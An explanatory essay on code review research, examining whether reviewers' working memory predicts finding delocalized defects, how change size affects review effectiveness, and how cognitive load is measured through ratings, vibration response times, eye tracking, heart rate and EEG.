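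Dunsmore's students received complete classes in a suitable order and had an hour and a half for 200 lines. Someone who reviews a pull request today sees edited fragments of classes, listed by path, and probably can't spend that long on every change of this size. Editing a method may also make its old specification wrong, so the reviewer can't rely on it for the code under review. Specifications remain useful for unchanged methods that the new code calls, such as a library method or the main routine in the Fortran database.

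The checklist needs the least adaptation. A reviewer can ask whether the arguments to any call in a diff are in the right order, without first drawing diagrams or describing every method. The question works only if the reviewer then reads the called method's definition, and a team that has never recorded this kind of defect may not think to include the question on its checklist.

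## Do people with more working memory find more delocalized defects?

Unlike Dunsmore and Abdelnabi, Baum and colleagues measured their readers' working memory. They ran their experiment for six weeks in 2017 and describe it as the first on working memory capacity and review effectiveness. Participants reviewed three changes to jEdit, including the column change with the swapped arguments, and then took an operation span test. People who recalled more letters in the test tended to have found more delocalized defects. The association was modest and did not extend to other kinds of defect.

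### Three reviews and a memory test

Baum and colleagues wanted professional developers, who are hard to bring into a laboratory, so they built a browser-based review tool and advertised it through personal contacts, mailing lists and social media. One software company's whole development team of 16 also took part, one at a time, in a quiet room with standardized hardware. Ninety-two people submitted at least the first review, and 50 finished all three. Of the 50, 46 were professionals, 40 had at least three years of professional experience and 32 reviewed code at least once a week. None had ever contributed to jEdit. Participants with above-median efficiency entered a draw for three prizes of 200 euros, a mild incentive to do well.

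Everyone started with the column change as a warm-up and then reviewed the two larger changes in random order. One moved file operations from an old interface for background tasks to a new one. The other let users combine two search options, whole words and regular expressions (patterns that can match many different strings). The tool also varied the order of the change parts for a separate question about reading order. There was no time limit, and the median participant took 84 minutes.

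The three changes contained 22 defects. Three were already in jEdit's code, and the researchers planted the rest, which ranged from misspelled messages to a fault that could stall a program running several tasks at once. One participant commented, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad." Two of the researchers independently judged which defects were delocalized and then compared their answers. They counted six, three of which were swapped arguments in a method call.

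Participants saw two-pane diffs with up to four unchanged lines around each edit. They could expand an edit to show the whole method, but they could not open any other code and did not need to, because the evidence for every defect was within the change. That makes the experiment a better test of memory than Dunsmore's, in which the non-local defects depended on information outside the inspected code. It is still not a pure test, because participants could scroll freely and use the browser's search function, and some searched a lot. A reviewer who reaches the call and searches for `columnMoved` has much less to remember.

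The span test came last. It had ten series of three to seven letters, so the maximum score was 50. Baum and colleagues made it optional because it is tiring and because working memory capacity is a component of general intelligence, which people may not want to reveal. Forty-five of the 50 participants took it.

### Comparing reviewers in pairs

The average participant found 2.1 of the six delocalized defects (35 per cent) and 6.3 of the other 16 (40 per cent). Baum and colleagues tested whether the span score was related to these counts using Kendall's tau, a correlation that depends only on participants' ranks.

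Suppose Anna scores 48 on the span test and finds three delocalized defects, Ben scores 40 and finds one, and Carl scores 44 and finds none. Anna has a higher span score and found more defects than either Ben or Carl, so those two pairs agree. Carl has a higher span score than Ben but found fewer defects, so that pair disagrees. Tau is therefore (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. It would be 1 if every pair agreed and 0 if agreeing and disagreeing pairs were equally common. The experiment used a version that also adjusts for ties, which are frequent when nobody can find more than six defects.

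For delocalized defects, tau was 0.24. Leaving ties aside, this means that the person with the higher span score also found more of these defects in about 62 per cent of pairs. Tau was −0.01 for the other defects and 0.05 for all defects together.

If memory and delocalized defects were unrelated, a correlation of 0.24 or more would turn up in about two of every hundred samples like this one (p = 0.0186). Running several tests makes a chance finding more likely, so Baum and colleagues applied the Bonferroni-Holm correction. With two tests, the smaller p-value has to be below 0.05 / 2 = 0.025, and if it is, the other is compared with 0.05. The result for delocalized defects is significant under this correction, but the result for all defects (p = 0.31) is not.

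The result only narrowly passes the 0.025 threshold. The test was one-sided: it looked only for a positive association, which the researchers had predicted. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value to 0.037, which is above the threshold. The researchers also corrected separately for each of their three research questions. If they had corrected for all nine main hypotheses in the paper together, the threshold for this result would have been 0.01. Both choices are defensible, but a result that depends on them needs repeating. A rough 95 per cent interval for tau, calculated from the p-value, runs from barely above zero to nearly 0.5.

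Baum and colleagues also correlated the defect counts with other things they knew about the participants:

| Kendall's tau with | Delocalized defects found | Other defects found |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Current review practice | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Company setting | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Span score | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Professional experience | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Screen height | 0.22 | 0.20 |
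| Java experience | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The span score predicted how many delocalized defects people found no better than years of professional experience did, and only slightly better than screen height, a result that may reflect the company's hardware. But the span score stood out because it correlated only with delocalized defects. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that people with high scores are cleverer in general and therefore better at every part of reviewing, because they should then have found more local defects too. However, Baum and colleagues did not test whether the two correlations differ from each other, and with 45 people the true values could be fairly close.

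High scorers did not simply take longer either, as the span score was almost unrelated to reviewing time (0.07).

### How much ten points are worth

A correlation considers one factor at a time, so Baum and colleagues also fitted a regression, which estimates how the number of delocalized defects varies with each factor while the others stay the same:

*D* = −3.69 + 0.0865*S* + 0.0215*T* + 0.27*P* + 0.85*C*

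Here *D* is the predicted number of delocalized defects found, *S* is the span score, *T* is the reviewing time in minutes, *P* is the level of current review practice, and *C* is 1 for participants in the company and 0 for those online. For two online participants with the same level of practice and the same reviewing time, the model predicts that one with a span score of 45 will find 10 × 0.0865 = 0.87 more of the six delocalized defects than one with a span score of 35.

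To make up the difference, the first person would have to spend about 40 minutes longer reviewing (0.87 / 0.0215), when the average participant spent 59 minutes on all three reviews. Working at the company is associated with finding about as many extra defects as having a span score ten points higher. The company's developers may have been more motivated, or less distracted, than people working alone at home. Their reviewing times also fell less between the first large review and the second.

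The four factors together account for about half of the variation in *D*, but the coefficients probably overstate their effects. A stepwise procedure chose these factors from a list of about a dozen, keeping those that improved the fit enough to justify a more complicated model. Factors chosen this way tend to look stronger than they are, because the procedure uses the same data to select them and to estimate their effects. When the same procedure was used to predict the total number of defects found, it kept only reviewing time.

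The time coefficient does not prove that a slower review would help a particular person, either, because people who enjoy reviewing, or who notice early that they are finding defects, may choose to continue for longer.

### Is a good memory necessary?

Baum and colleagues suggested that a high working memory span score is necessary but not sufficient for finding many delocalized defects. When they plotted scores against defects found, people with low scores did not find many, and some people with high scores also found few.

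The plot doesn't show that a high span score is necessary for finding many defects. Half of the participants scored 45 or more out of 50, so there were few low scorers who could have disproved the claim. Even if memory mattered only slightly, most of the people who found many defects would be near the top of the scale, because most participants were. A reviewer with a poor memory can also compensate by writing down the order of the arguments or searching for the definition, and the browser allowed both. It seems safer to say that a higher span score improved the odds of finding many defects.

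So many volunteers scored near full marks that the test can't rank them properly, which usually weakens a correlation. The average score was 41.9, about four points higher than expected from an earlier study of a different population. The volunteers were also probably better and more motivated reviewers than average. Baum and colleagues expect a stronger effect in a more representative sample. They also acknowledge that the high scores could come from a flaw in their version of the test.

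The people who dropped out are a harder problem. On average, they had less review practice and had done worse on the warm-up than those who stayed. If some of them quit because they couldn't keep the larger changes in mind, the experiment lost the people whose working memory was most likely to affect their results. Memory span was tested only at the end, so their scores are unknown.

Putting the test last may also have lowered scores, since tired people remember fewer letters. Participants who had felt fresh at the start scored somewhat higher (tau 0.23), and those who had already worked many hours that day scored somewhat lower (−0.20), so the score partly reflects how tired participants were. Tiredness probably doesn't explain the main result, though, because feeling fresh was only weakly related to finding delocalized defects (0.11).

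The defects may be the most limited part of the evidence. The 50 participants found delocalized defects 105 times in total, and 38 of those finds were of the one in the warm-up. Three of the six delocalized defects were swapped arguments, so the result could partly reflect how well people remember the order of two items. The study also labeled each defect only as delocalized or not, without recording how far apart its pieces were. A proper test of memory would vary that distance and check whether people with low working memory scores fall further behind as it grows.

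Experimenters can't ethically change people's working memory capacity, so studies like this one can only find associations between capacity and review performance. *Online Material for "Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance"* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2018) provides the raw data, software and analysis scripts publicly, so others can repeat the study.

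### Knowledge in place of memory

Everyone in the experiment reviewed unfamiliar code, which may have made working memory more important than it is at work. Bergersen and Gustafsson (2011), in *Programming Skill, Knowledge and Working Memory Among Professional Software Developers*, attribute working memory's influence on programming performance to knowledge. They start from investment theory, which holds that people use their general mental abilities to acquire knowledge and then rely on that knowledge to perform. If working memory helps programmers only by helping them learn, two programmers with equal knowledge should perform about equally well, even if one has more working memory.

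Testing this requires a measure of skill that doesn't rely on job titles or years of experience. *Construction and Validation of an Instrument for Measuring Programming Skill* describes one that Bergersen and his colleagues built from actual work. Sixty-five professional developers from eight countries solved 19 Java tasks over two days, and the researchers used a statistical model (the Rasch model) to place task difficulty and developer skill on a common scale.

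Knowledge could substitute for memory in review as well, since a maintainer who wrote `columnMoved` last month already knows the order of its arguments. If so, the span score should matter most for newcomers and least for people reviewing their own team's code, which is the usual situation. Baum and colleagues could not check this, because they asked about experience but did not test knowledge, and all their participants were in effect newcomers.

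### Later studies of memory and code

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the memory result. The closest studies used different tasks or memory tests, and most found little or no relationship.

In *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021) studied people who worked through programs in their heads. They could remember about seven variables with their values, and they sometimes accidentally swapped the values of two variables. Swapped arguments might strain a reviewer's memory in the same way, since the reviewer could remember both `from` and `to` and still get their order wrong. But the result concerns a limit that people share, and doesn't show that those with higher span scores make fewer such slips.

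In *Do Attention and Memory Explain the Performance of Software Developers?*, Piantadosi, Scalabrino and colleagues asked 32 participants, mostly students, to fix two bugs and write two new features, with 30 minutes for each task. Working memory had practically no correlation with the correctness of the solutions (0.009) or with the time people took (−0.032). Programming experience predicted both, although it explained very little of the variation in correctness.

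This does not contradict the jEdit result. Piantadosi and colleagues chose problems that required no knowledge of other software components, and memory made no difference to local defects in the jEdit experiment either. Their memory test was also quite different. Participants translated symbols into digits as fast as they could while the key stayed on the screen, which depends at least as much on speed as on how much a person can hold in mind. The tasks were also hard, and participants used the full half hour in 59 per cent of cases.

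Piantadosi and colleagues also report on a 2018 experiment by Oliveira and others, in which 109 developers looked for misuses of programming interfaces that could make software insecure. This task is closer to reviewing because the developers were reading code. Their ability to spot the problems was unrelated to their results on cognitive tests, and a 2021 replication came to a similar conclusion. Finding such a misuse probably depends on knowing how the interface behaves, and a developer who never learned that can't make up for it by remembering more of the code.

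In the most recent comparable study, *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (Broccia, Vegas and Ferrari, 2026), 38 master's students in Madrid looked for problems in written requirements for two video games. Each student worked once from text alone and once from text with a diagram. The memory test was the same type as in the jEdit experiment, but used digits instead of letters. Memory on its own had no significant association with how accurately the students detected problems (p = 0.69).

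That figure is less informative than it looks because the statistical model also includes combinations of memory with the diagram and with a mental rotation test. Unless Broccia and colleagues centred the scores on their average, the memory figure applies to someone with a rotation score of zero, and nobody in the study scored below 0.775 out of 1.

Broccia and colleagues did find that students with high scores on both tests detected problems less accurately when they had the diagram. The p-value was 0.077, which counts as significant only because the researchers set the threshold at 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. At least half of the students had a perfect rotation score, which the researchers say makes effects involving rotation hard to interpret. They also mention an earlier experiment on class diagrams by Sharif and others, in which memory scores correlated only weakly and inconsistently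 with finding defects.

The Madrid students' detection score combined different kinds of problem. A reader has to compare separate passages to tell whether two requirements contradict each other, but can spot a vague word like "quickly" in a single sentence. The jEdit experiment would also have found no link with working memory if its researchers had looked only at the total number of defects. So the later studies did not test the jEdit experiment's claim about delocalized defects.

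Even so, other researchers have built on the claim. *First Come First Served* (2022), a study of file position in code review, suggests that reviewers might deplete their working memory on the first files and have less left for the last ones. The jEdit result does not support this. Capacity is how much a person can hold in mind at one time, and a difference in capacity between people does not show that anyone's capacity runs down during a review. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) states that the demands of review often exceed working memory capacity, citing Baum's work among others. But the jEdit experiment did not measure whether any reviewer's capacity was exceeded, and Rahman and colleagues' own data come from pull requests and include no memory tests.

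### Choosing reviewers by their memory

Baum and colleagues propose that teams could assign changes with more potential for delocalized defects to reviewers with more working memory. A computer can administer the working memory test in about ten minutes, and the result could be one factor in a tool's reviewer recommendations. Broccia and colleagues also recommend considering people's cognitive profiles when assigning inspections.

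The evidence is too weak to justify choosing reviewers by their working memory span scores. A manager who used the scores to choose between two reviewers would pick the one who finds more delocalized defects about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Recent review practice was a slightly better predictor in the same experiment, and a team can check that in its own records. The manager would also need to know in advance which changes are likely to contain delocalized defects. Among developers who mostly score near the maximum, a short span test would often rank people on a difference of only a letter or two.

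Privacy is another objection. People in the experiment could refuse the test, and online participants were anonymous. Five of those who finished still declined it, including three of the 15 from the company. These numbers are too small to mean much, and some people may just have been tired. But an employee can't refuse as easily when a manager asks for the score, and once the company has a number related to general intelligence, somebody may want to use it for promotions or layoffs.

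The policy could also create the differences it is meant to manage. Reviewers with low scores would get simpler changes and so less practice at relating distant pieces of code, while their colleagues got better at it. They would also learn less about the difficult parts of the system, and teams review code partly to spread that knowledge. Working memory tends to decline in later life, so older developers might lose the demanding reviews despite knowing the code best.

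Baum and colleagues also conclude from the same data that people with average abilities can still do valuable reviews. This conclusion is better supported, because memory was related to finding only some defects, and reviewing time and practice were also related to finding those defects. They argue that people become good reviewers largely through learning, and that tools should help those with less working memory overcome their limits. They also suggest that researchers measure working memory in review experiments, where participants can give consent and the score doesn't affect anybody's job.

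## Do reviewers miss more in large changes because of memory?

Code review guides commonly advise developers to keep changes small. Baum and colleagues point out that most of this advice comes from interviews and watching teams at work. Their jEdit experiment allowed a controlled test because every participant reviewed one small change and two large ones. On average, participants found 59 per cent of the defects in the small change and 35 per cent of those in the large ones.

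These averages are a poor comparison because the changes contained different kinds of defects, and some kinds are much easier to spot than others. The researchers therefore also compared results for a single kind of defect.

### The same mistake in a small and a large change

They chose swapped arguments in a method call as the kind of defect to compare. The small column change contained one such defect, and the large change that moved file operations to a new interface contained two. Comparing more kinds of defects would have made the experiment longer, and a change with 31 visible lines has little room for planted defects.

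Reviewers found the swapped arguments in 38 of 50 reviews of the small change (76 per cent). Of the 25 participants who reviewed the file-operations change next, nine found one of its two swaps (36 per cent) and eight found the other (32 per cent). Of the other 25, who reviewed it last, ten found the first of these swaps (40 per cent) and eight found the second (32 per cent).

Since everybody reviewed both changes, Baum and colleagues could compare each person's two results using McNemar's test. The test ignores people who found both defects or neither, because their results don't show which was harder to find. Among the first 25, nine found both the swap in the small change and the first swap in the large one, six found neither, and ten found only the one in the small change. If the two defects were equally hard to find, each of these ten people would have been equally likely to find either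 one, so the chance that all ten would find the one in the small change would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001. The other three comparisons gave p-values between 0.0005 and 0.006, all below the strictest threshold for four tests (0.0125).

The effect size, Cohen's *g*, is the share of these same people on the more common side, minus one half. Ten out of ten gives 0.5, the highest possible value. For those who reviewed the file-operations change last, the values were 0.41 (10 of 11) and 0.42 (12 of 13). All of these count as large, but a *g* of 0.5 doesn't mean that everyone did worse on the large change. The fall from 76 to 36 per cent gives a better idea of the difference.

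The four results also overlap, because they come from two groups of 25 people and a single large change. The small and large changes also contained different defects, though of the same type. In the small change, the names `getToIndex` and `getFromIndex` make the mistake almost obvious. The definition came directly before the call, so a reviewer could probably see both on the screen at once and had little to remember.

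The small change was the warm-up, so participants always reviewed it first, when they were freshest but also new to the tool and the code. Baum and colleagues accepted this weakness because other evidence on change size already existed.

### Did people with less working memory lose more?

If large changes overload working memory, people with low span scores should do especially badly on them. Baum and colleagues looked for a larger drop among these participants, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

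This is only weak evidence against memory as the cause. Showing that one group's drop is larger than another's takes many more participants than showing that there is a drop at all, and only 45 participants had span scores, most of them near the maximum. Overload might also affect nearly everyone. The file-operations change had 15 parts, and a reviewer who can hold five chunks may struggle with it almost as much as one who can hold three. The researchers also assumed that a change about ten times as large would impose more mental load, but they did not measure the load in either the small or the large changes.

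In their published averages, the share of delocalized defects found fell from 76 per cent in the small change to 27 per cent in the two large ones, while the share of other defects found fell only from 50 to 38 per cent. Memory could explain this pattern, whereas a bored or tired reader would probably miss more of both kinds. But this comparison again mixes different types of defect.

Baum and colleagues could not tell whether reviewers were overloaded despite trying hard or put in less effort than the large changes needed.

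### Reading faster

Reviewers might miss more in large changes because they read them faster. The experiment's averages show how people used their time:

| | Column change (small) | File-operations change | Search change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible lines | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Change parts | 3 | 15 | 21 |
| Minutes spent | 8.5 | 23.9 | 26.9 |
| Lines per minute | 3.7 | 20.5 | 8.7 |
| Minutes per change part | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
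| Defects found | 59% | 35% | 35% |

Participants read the file-operations change more than five times as fast as the small one. Some of this gap is misleading. Many lines in the file-operations change were moved code, which a reviewer can reasonably skim. Every review also takes some time to get into, which makes small reviews look slow per line. *DeputyDev* (2025), a report on an industrial trial of an AI review assistant, lists switching context as the main overhead of a review, regardless of its size.

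If speed were the whole explanation, a reviewer who spent as much time per line on a large change as on a small one would find the same share of defects in both. Participants would also have found a larger share of the defects in the search change than in the file-operations change, because they read the search change at less than half the speed. They found 35 per cent in both, but the search change had more complicated code, which may have cancelled out the advantage of slower reading.

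The results of the last review are also hard to explain by speed. Participants spent about 21 minutes on it, compared with 30 on the first large review, and found fewer defects overall (3.0 instead of 3.7). But they found about as many delocalized ones (0.68 and 0.66 on average). Hurrying seems to have made them miss more local defects but not more delocalized ones, unless practice with the code helped them find delocalized defects they would otherwise have missed.

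Some evidence outside the experiment supports the speed explanation. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes a study in which reviewers had gone through files faster when those files later turned out to be defective. The study doesn't show that speed caused the misses, since those files may have been harder to review for other reasons.

### Motivation, fatigue and search

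Reviewers may also lose motivation when faced with a large change. *On the Need for a New Generation of Code Review Tools* (Baum and Schneider, 2016) drew on interviews with 24 software professionals from 19 companies, and large changes were among their most common complaints. One interviewee said that reviewers facing a big pile have little motivation and probably don't take the necessary care. If low motivation is the main cause, a reward for finding defects should narrow the gap between small and large changes. Low motivation could also be why people read faster, so the two explanations may describe the same behaviour.

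Fatigue should make people do worse the longer they have been reviewing, even if the change stays the same. The jEdit experiment shows little sign of this for swapped arguments, because people who reviewed the file-operations change last found them about as often as those who reviewed it earlier. Attention may still fade during much longer reviews. Baum and Schneider argue that review works well only within a certain range of speeds and that concentration fades after a while. Together, these limits would cap how much code one person can review effectively in a session, even if none of the code required remembering distant code.

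Large changes also give a reviewer more places to look and more pairs of parts to compare. Three parts make three pairs, but 15 make 105 and 21 make 210. In most pairs the two parts are unrelated, but the reviewer has to work out which pairs matter. Even a reviewer who remembered every line could fail to compare the right two parts.

The demands of search and memory should both make delocalized defects harder to find in large changes, so their effects are easy to confuse. If search is the problem, adding unrelated files should lower detection even with the call and the definition side by side, whereas if memory is the problem, moving them apart should lower it even in a change of the same size. The comparison of swapped arguments can't separate the two explanations because the small change had fewer parts and also kept the call next to the definition.

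### More defects found, or more defects there?

Records from real projects cover far more reviews than any experiment, but they include only the defects that reviewers found. Suppose a 100-line change contains two defects and reviewers find 1.5 of them on average, while a 1,000-line change contains 20 and they find seven. Reviewers find almost five times as many defects in the large change, but their effectiveness, the share of defects they find, falls from 75 to 35 per cent.

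Baum and colleagues use this reasoning to interpret a 2014 study of open-source projects by Peter Rigby and others, which found that reviews of larger changes turned up more defects. The larger changes presumably contained more defects, so reviewers could have found more while missing a larger share. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a similar result from Beller and others (2014), who found that in one of two open-source projects, tasks that altered more code and more files led to more corrections during review. Neither result shows that reviewers are better at checking large changes.

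Dividing the number of defects found by document size doesn't solve the problem. If reviewers find fewer defects per page in long documents, they may be missing more, or there may be fewer per page to find. The number of later bug fixes also depends on how many defects the code had before review. Rahman and colleagues used this measure and found the lowest risk in pull requests of around ten files, so risk did not simply rise with size.

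### Workload in industrial inspections

The older industrial studies have this problem too, but they give a better idea of what reviewers do when the workload grows. On this question, researchers most often cite Tzvi Raz and Alan Yaung's *Factors Affecting Design Inspection Effectiveness in Software Development* (1997). Baum and colleagues cite it as evidence that inspectors detect defects more effectively when they have less to inspect. Others cite it as evidence of insufficient preparation or fading concentration. These readings are compatible, since a team with a long document and a fixed schedule will probably prepare less for each page and also get tired, but none of them isolates the effect of working memory.

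Preparation is also central to *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting* (Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues, 1999), which analysed 340 reviews at a Lucent development centre in Nuremberg. The 101 code reviews among them typically covered about 1,450 lines. The researchers used path analysis, a form of regression, to separate the direct link between size and defects found from the link that runs through preparation time. They worked with logarithms and measured each factor in standard deviations to compare the strengths of the links.

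For code, an increase of one standard deviation in size went with an increase of 0.287 standard deviations in preparation time, and an increase of one standard deviation in preparation time went with an increase of 0.56 in defects found. The indirect link between size and defects found, through preparation time, was therefore 0.287 × 0.56 = 0.16. The direct link was 0.13 and not statistically significant. Size accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in preparation time, so large components often got little more preparation than small ones. This fits the idea that people read large changes faster.

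Laitenberger and colleagues also found that preparation levelled off as the material grew. They attributed this to fatigue, because as far as they knew the company did not limit the number of reviewers. But they had also said that deadlines might make reviewers stop preparing, and their data fit either explanation.

Size and speed are even harder to separate in *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops, 1990), which covers 203 inspections at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Only 34 of those were of source code. Teams found fewer defects per page when they inspected more pages at once. But the rules limited meetings to two hours, so a team that used the full time had six minutes per page for a 20-page document and three for a 40-page one. In one place the paper attributes the result to the number of pages, and in another to the pace of the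 meeting.

### Splitting a large change

*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) reports a more direct test, in which 28 professional developers and graduate students reviewed the same edits either as one large change or as several smaller ones. Those who reviewed the smaller changes reported fewer false positives and looked for more context, but they did not find more defects or understand the reasons for the change better.

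If unrelated code makes reviewers forget what they have read, splitting the change should have helped, because it puts related edits together and removes much of the code between them. The result was closer to what we would expect if the total amount of work is the problem, in which case splitting should make little difference. However, with only 28 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement, and the result covers defects in general rather than delocalized ones.

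Experiments with larger changes are difficult because participants drop out. *First Come First Served* used a change with only five files, partly because its researchers expected more people to quit a longer review. Baum and colleagues lost 37 people, who tended to be weaker reviewers, during the two large reviews, so the measured gap between small and large changes is probably smaller than the true gap.

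## How is cognitive load measured while people read and review code?

Baum and colleagues assumed that their large jEdit changes put more load on reviewers than the small one, but they did not measure it. Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) gave the same three changes to 70 professional developers at an outsourcing company in India and asked them after each review how demanding it had been. In the small change and one of the large ones, developers who reported more load found more defects, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

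Researchers can't observe cognitive load directly, so they infer it from people's own ratings, how quickly they respond to a second task, or measurements of their eyes, heart or brain. All of these can also change for reasons unrelated to remembering code, so a high score can have several explanations.

### Asking people

The simplest method is to ask people to rate their own mental effort. The Paas scale, which comes from research on learning, does this with one or two questions, each with nine possible answers. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students used it between programming questions to rate their mental effort and the difficulty of the work. The scale takes only seconds to complete, but researchers can't tell from a single effort rating what the effort went into.

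The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, has been the standard questionnaire for nearly 40 years. People rate the mental demand, physical demand and time pressure of a task, as well as their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did. Many researchers average the six ratings. A reviewer with a meeting in ten minutes will report more time pressure, and one who dislikes the code will report more frustration, even if neither has more to remember.

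Gonçalves and colleagues chose a questionnaire that Krell published in 2017, because participants could fill it in online and it did not interrupt their reviews. Six of its questions concern mental load (the demands of the task) and six concern mental effort. People answer each on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average is their score for cognitive load. This average can hide differences between load and effort. Someone who finds a change overwhelming and gives up (averaging 6 for load and 2 for effort) might get the same score of 4 as someone who finds it easy but reads it with great care (2 for load and 6 for effort).

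On average, the developers in India found 12.5 per cent of the defects in the small change, and 7.5 and 2.4 per cent in the two large ones, far less than Baum's participants had found in the same changes. In the hardest change, they found about one defect for every four or five reviews. Most had little or no experience of code review.

Reviewers found so few defects that there was little variation for cognitive load to explain. Those who reported higher load found a larger share of the defects in the small change (p < 0.05) and, less convincingly, in one of the large changes (p < 0.1). Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that inexperienced reviewers have to make an effort to find any defects. The association could also arise because people who gave up early reported little load, or because finding a defect made people remember the review as demanding.

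The researchers had planned a mediation analysis to test whether guidance improves reviews by lowering reviewers' cognitive load. That analysis makes sense only if the guidance improves reviews, and the evidence that it did was too weak, so the researchers could not determine whether cognitive load explains performance.

Two results give some support to the questionnaire as a measure of load. More experienced reviewers reported less load (r = −0.38), as expected if load depends on the person as well as the task. In the large change where higher load went with finding more defects, higher stress went with finding fewer, so the questionnaire was probably not just measuring stress.

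### Responding to a vibration

A rating depends on what people notice and remember about their own effort. Researchers can use a second task, such as responding to a simple signal, to measure load while people are still working. Responses should slow down when the main task demands more attention.

White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, used a small motor that vibrated against the participant's shoulder or arm every three to five seconds. Participants pressed a button on their thumb whenever they felt a vibration. Twenty computer science students each read six pieces of Java code of about 30 to 70 lines. They could consult Gemini, Google's chatbot, for three of the pieces. After each piece, they answered four questions about the code without Gemini, then filled in the NASA-TLX.

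The researchers discarded responses faster than 100 milliseconds as accidental and counted anything slower than 2.5 seconds as a miss. They took the base-2 logarithm of the remaining times to reduce the influence of a few very slow responses. On this scale, response times were 0.1536 higher when students had Gemini, an increase of 11.2 per cent (2^0.1536 = 1.112). A student who responded in 500 milliseconds without Gemini would have needed about 556 with it.

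The NASA-TLX ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.18), and White and colleagues conclude that the students did not notice their extra effort. They may be right, but the questionnaire was much less likely to detect a difference than the vibrations were. The vibrations produced 8,048 usable responses, whereas 20 students rating six tasks could complete at most 120 questionnaires. The students also gave their ratings after the quiz, which they always took without Gemini, so they may have been rating the quiz as much as the reading.

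Slower responses also don't show what the extra load consisted of. The researchers excluded the moments when students were typing, but students with Gemini still had a second screen to watch, explanations to read and questions to think up. These could delay a button press even if the students had no more code to remember than without it.

Responses were still 6.9 per cent slower during the quiz, when Gemini was no longer available. White and colleagues interpret this as a lasting slowdown caused by using the chatbot. Some students may instead have been reading the code properly for the first time, since it stayed on the screen during the quiz. About a quarter had relied on the chatbot's explanations instead of reading the code, and one wrote, "I then almost exclusively read the LLM output instead of the code."

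A second task may also disturb the work it is supposed to measure. A reviewer who is trying to remember the order of two arguments could forget it when the motor vibrates.

### Eyes and pupils

An eye tracker records where people look and for how long. In each fixation, the eye rests on one spot for roughly 300 milliseconds before jumping to another. Researchers count the fixations, add up their durations and measure the length of the jumps. They often treat long fixations as a sign of cognitive load, but these can also occur because the reader is interested.

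Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, recorded gaze and brain activity during code review. Thirty-seven students at the University of Michigan lay in a scanner and judged 60 real pull requests from open-source projects, with 25 seconds to accept or reject each one. The pull requests averaged 8.7 lines of code, 2.7 of them changed.

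Every pull request came with a picture of its supposed author, a man, a woman or a machine. People had written all the code, and the researchers varied the pictures so that different students saw the same code attributed to different authors. The students accepted 84 per cent of the pull requests supposedly written by women, 80 per cent of those by men and 78 per cent of those by machines. The supposed author had no significant effect on the overall number or duration of the students' fixations, so these measures gave no sign that the students found the "machine" code more taxing, even if they judged it more harshly. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, also used eye tracking and found that people reviewed a patch differently depending on whether they thought a human or a machine had written it.

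The gaze data differed between male and female reviewers. Men made more fixations, while women spent more of their time on the description of the change and the author's picture. A researcher who used the number of fixations as a load score would conclude that the men found the same pull requests more demanding, when they may just have read them differently. Huang and colleagues also compared the brain scans of men and women. A classifier distinguished the two groups with about 69 per cent accuracy, but the scans did not provide a load score.

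Measuring gaze in a scanner is also unreliable, and only 24 of the 37 students had complete eye-tracking data.

Pupils widen when people think hard, so researchers compare pupil size during a task with pupil size beforehand. Pupils also respond to light and emotion. An experimenter can keep the brightness of the room and screen constant, but when a developer switches from a dark editor to a white web page, their pupils will shrink however difficult the code is.

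### Heartbeats and brain waves

The time between heartbeats varies slightly, and it tends to vary less under strain. Suppose four successive intervals last 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds. The differences between neighbours are 50, −60 and 50. A common measure of heart-rate variability squares these differences, averages them and takes the square root:

√((2500 + 3600 + 2500) / 3) ≈ 54 milliseconds.

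Researchers would interpret lower heart-rate variability during a review than at rest as a sign of load. But psychologists also use it to measure stress, so it is a poor way to distinguish a reviewer who has too much to remember from one who is worried about a deadline. Breathing and movement also affect it.

Wristbands and similar sensors make such recordings possible at work. *Beyond Productivity* (2026) points out that these sensors can distinguish levels of load that the experimenter sets in controlled studies, but that it is unclear how much they reveal about the load developers perceive in practice. In everyday work, a demanding task may also be longer or of a different kind, and each person's body responds differently. Researchers have to account for these differences before they can attribute a change in the signal to load.

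Hijazi and colleagues have also used bodily signals to predict the quality of a review. *NRevisit* (2025), a paper on measuring how understandable code is, cites their work on iReview, a tool that evaluates code reviews using biofeedback. Such a tool could be useful without measuring memory. If reviewers tend to miss defects in code that barely changes their pulse or pupil size, the tool could flag that code for a second look without determining whether they were bored, tired or overloaded.

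Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Software separates the signal into frequency bands, and researchers compare the strength of each band during the task with its strength at rest. Theta waves (about four to eight cycles per second) often become stronger when people concentrate, and alpha waves (about eight to thirteen) often become weaker. If theta power is 10 units at rest and 13 during reading, it has increased by 30 per cent. Blinking and tensing the jaw also produce electrical signals, which researchers have to remove.

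*Understanding Programming Expertise* (Crk, Kluthe and Stefik, 2016) found that changes in students' brain waves during code comprehension indicated how far they had progressed through their degree and how experienced they considered themselves. This supports the idea that the same code puts a different load on different people. A study that gives each of two groups of reviewers a different code change could therefore mistake a difference in experience for a difference between the code changes.

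Theta waves are not specific to remembering code, either. *Role of the EEG Theta Network During Software Production*, a study of 11 experienced programmers, found activity in the same theta network when they read ordinary text, read code and wrote programs. The waves were strongest during programming.

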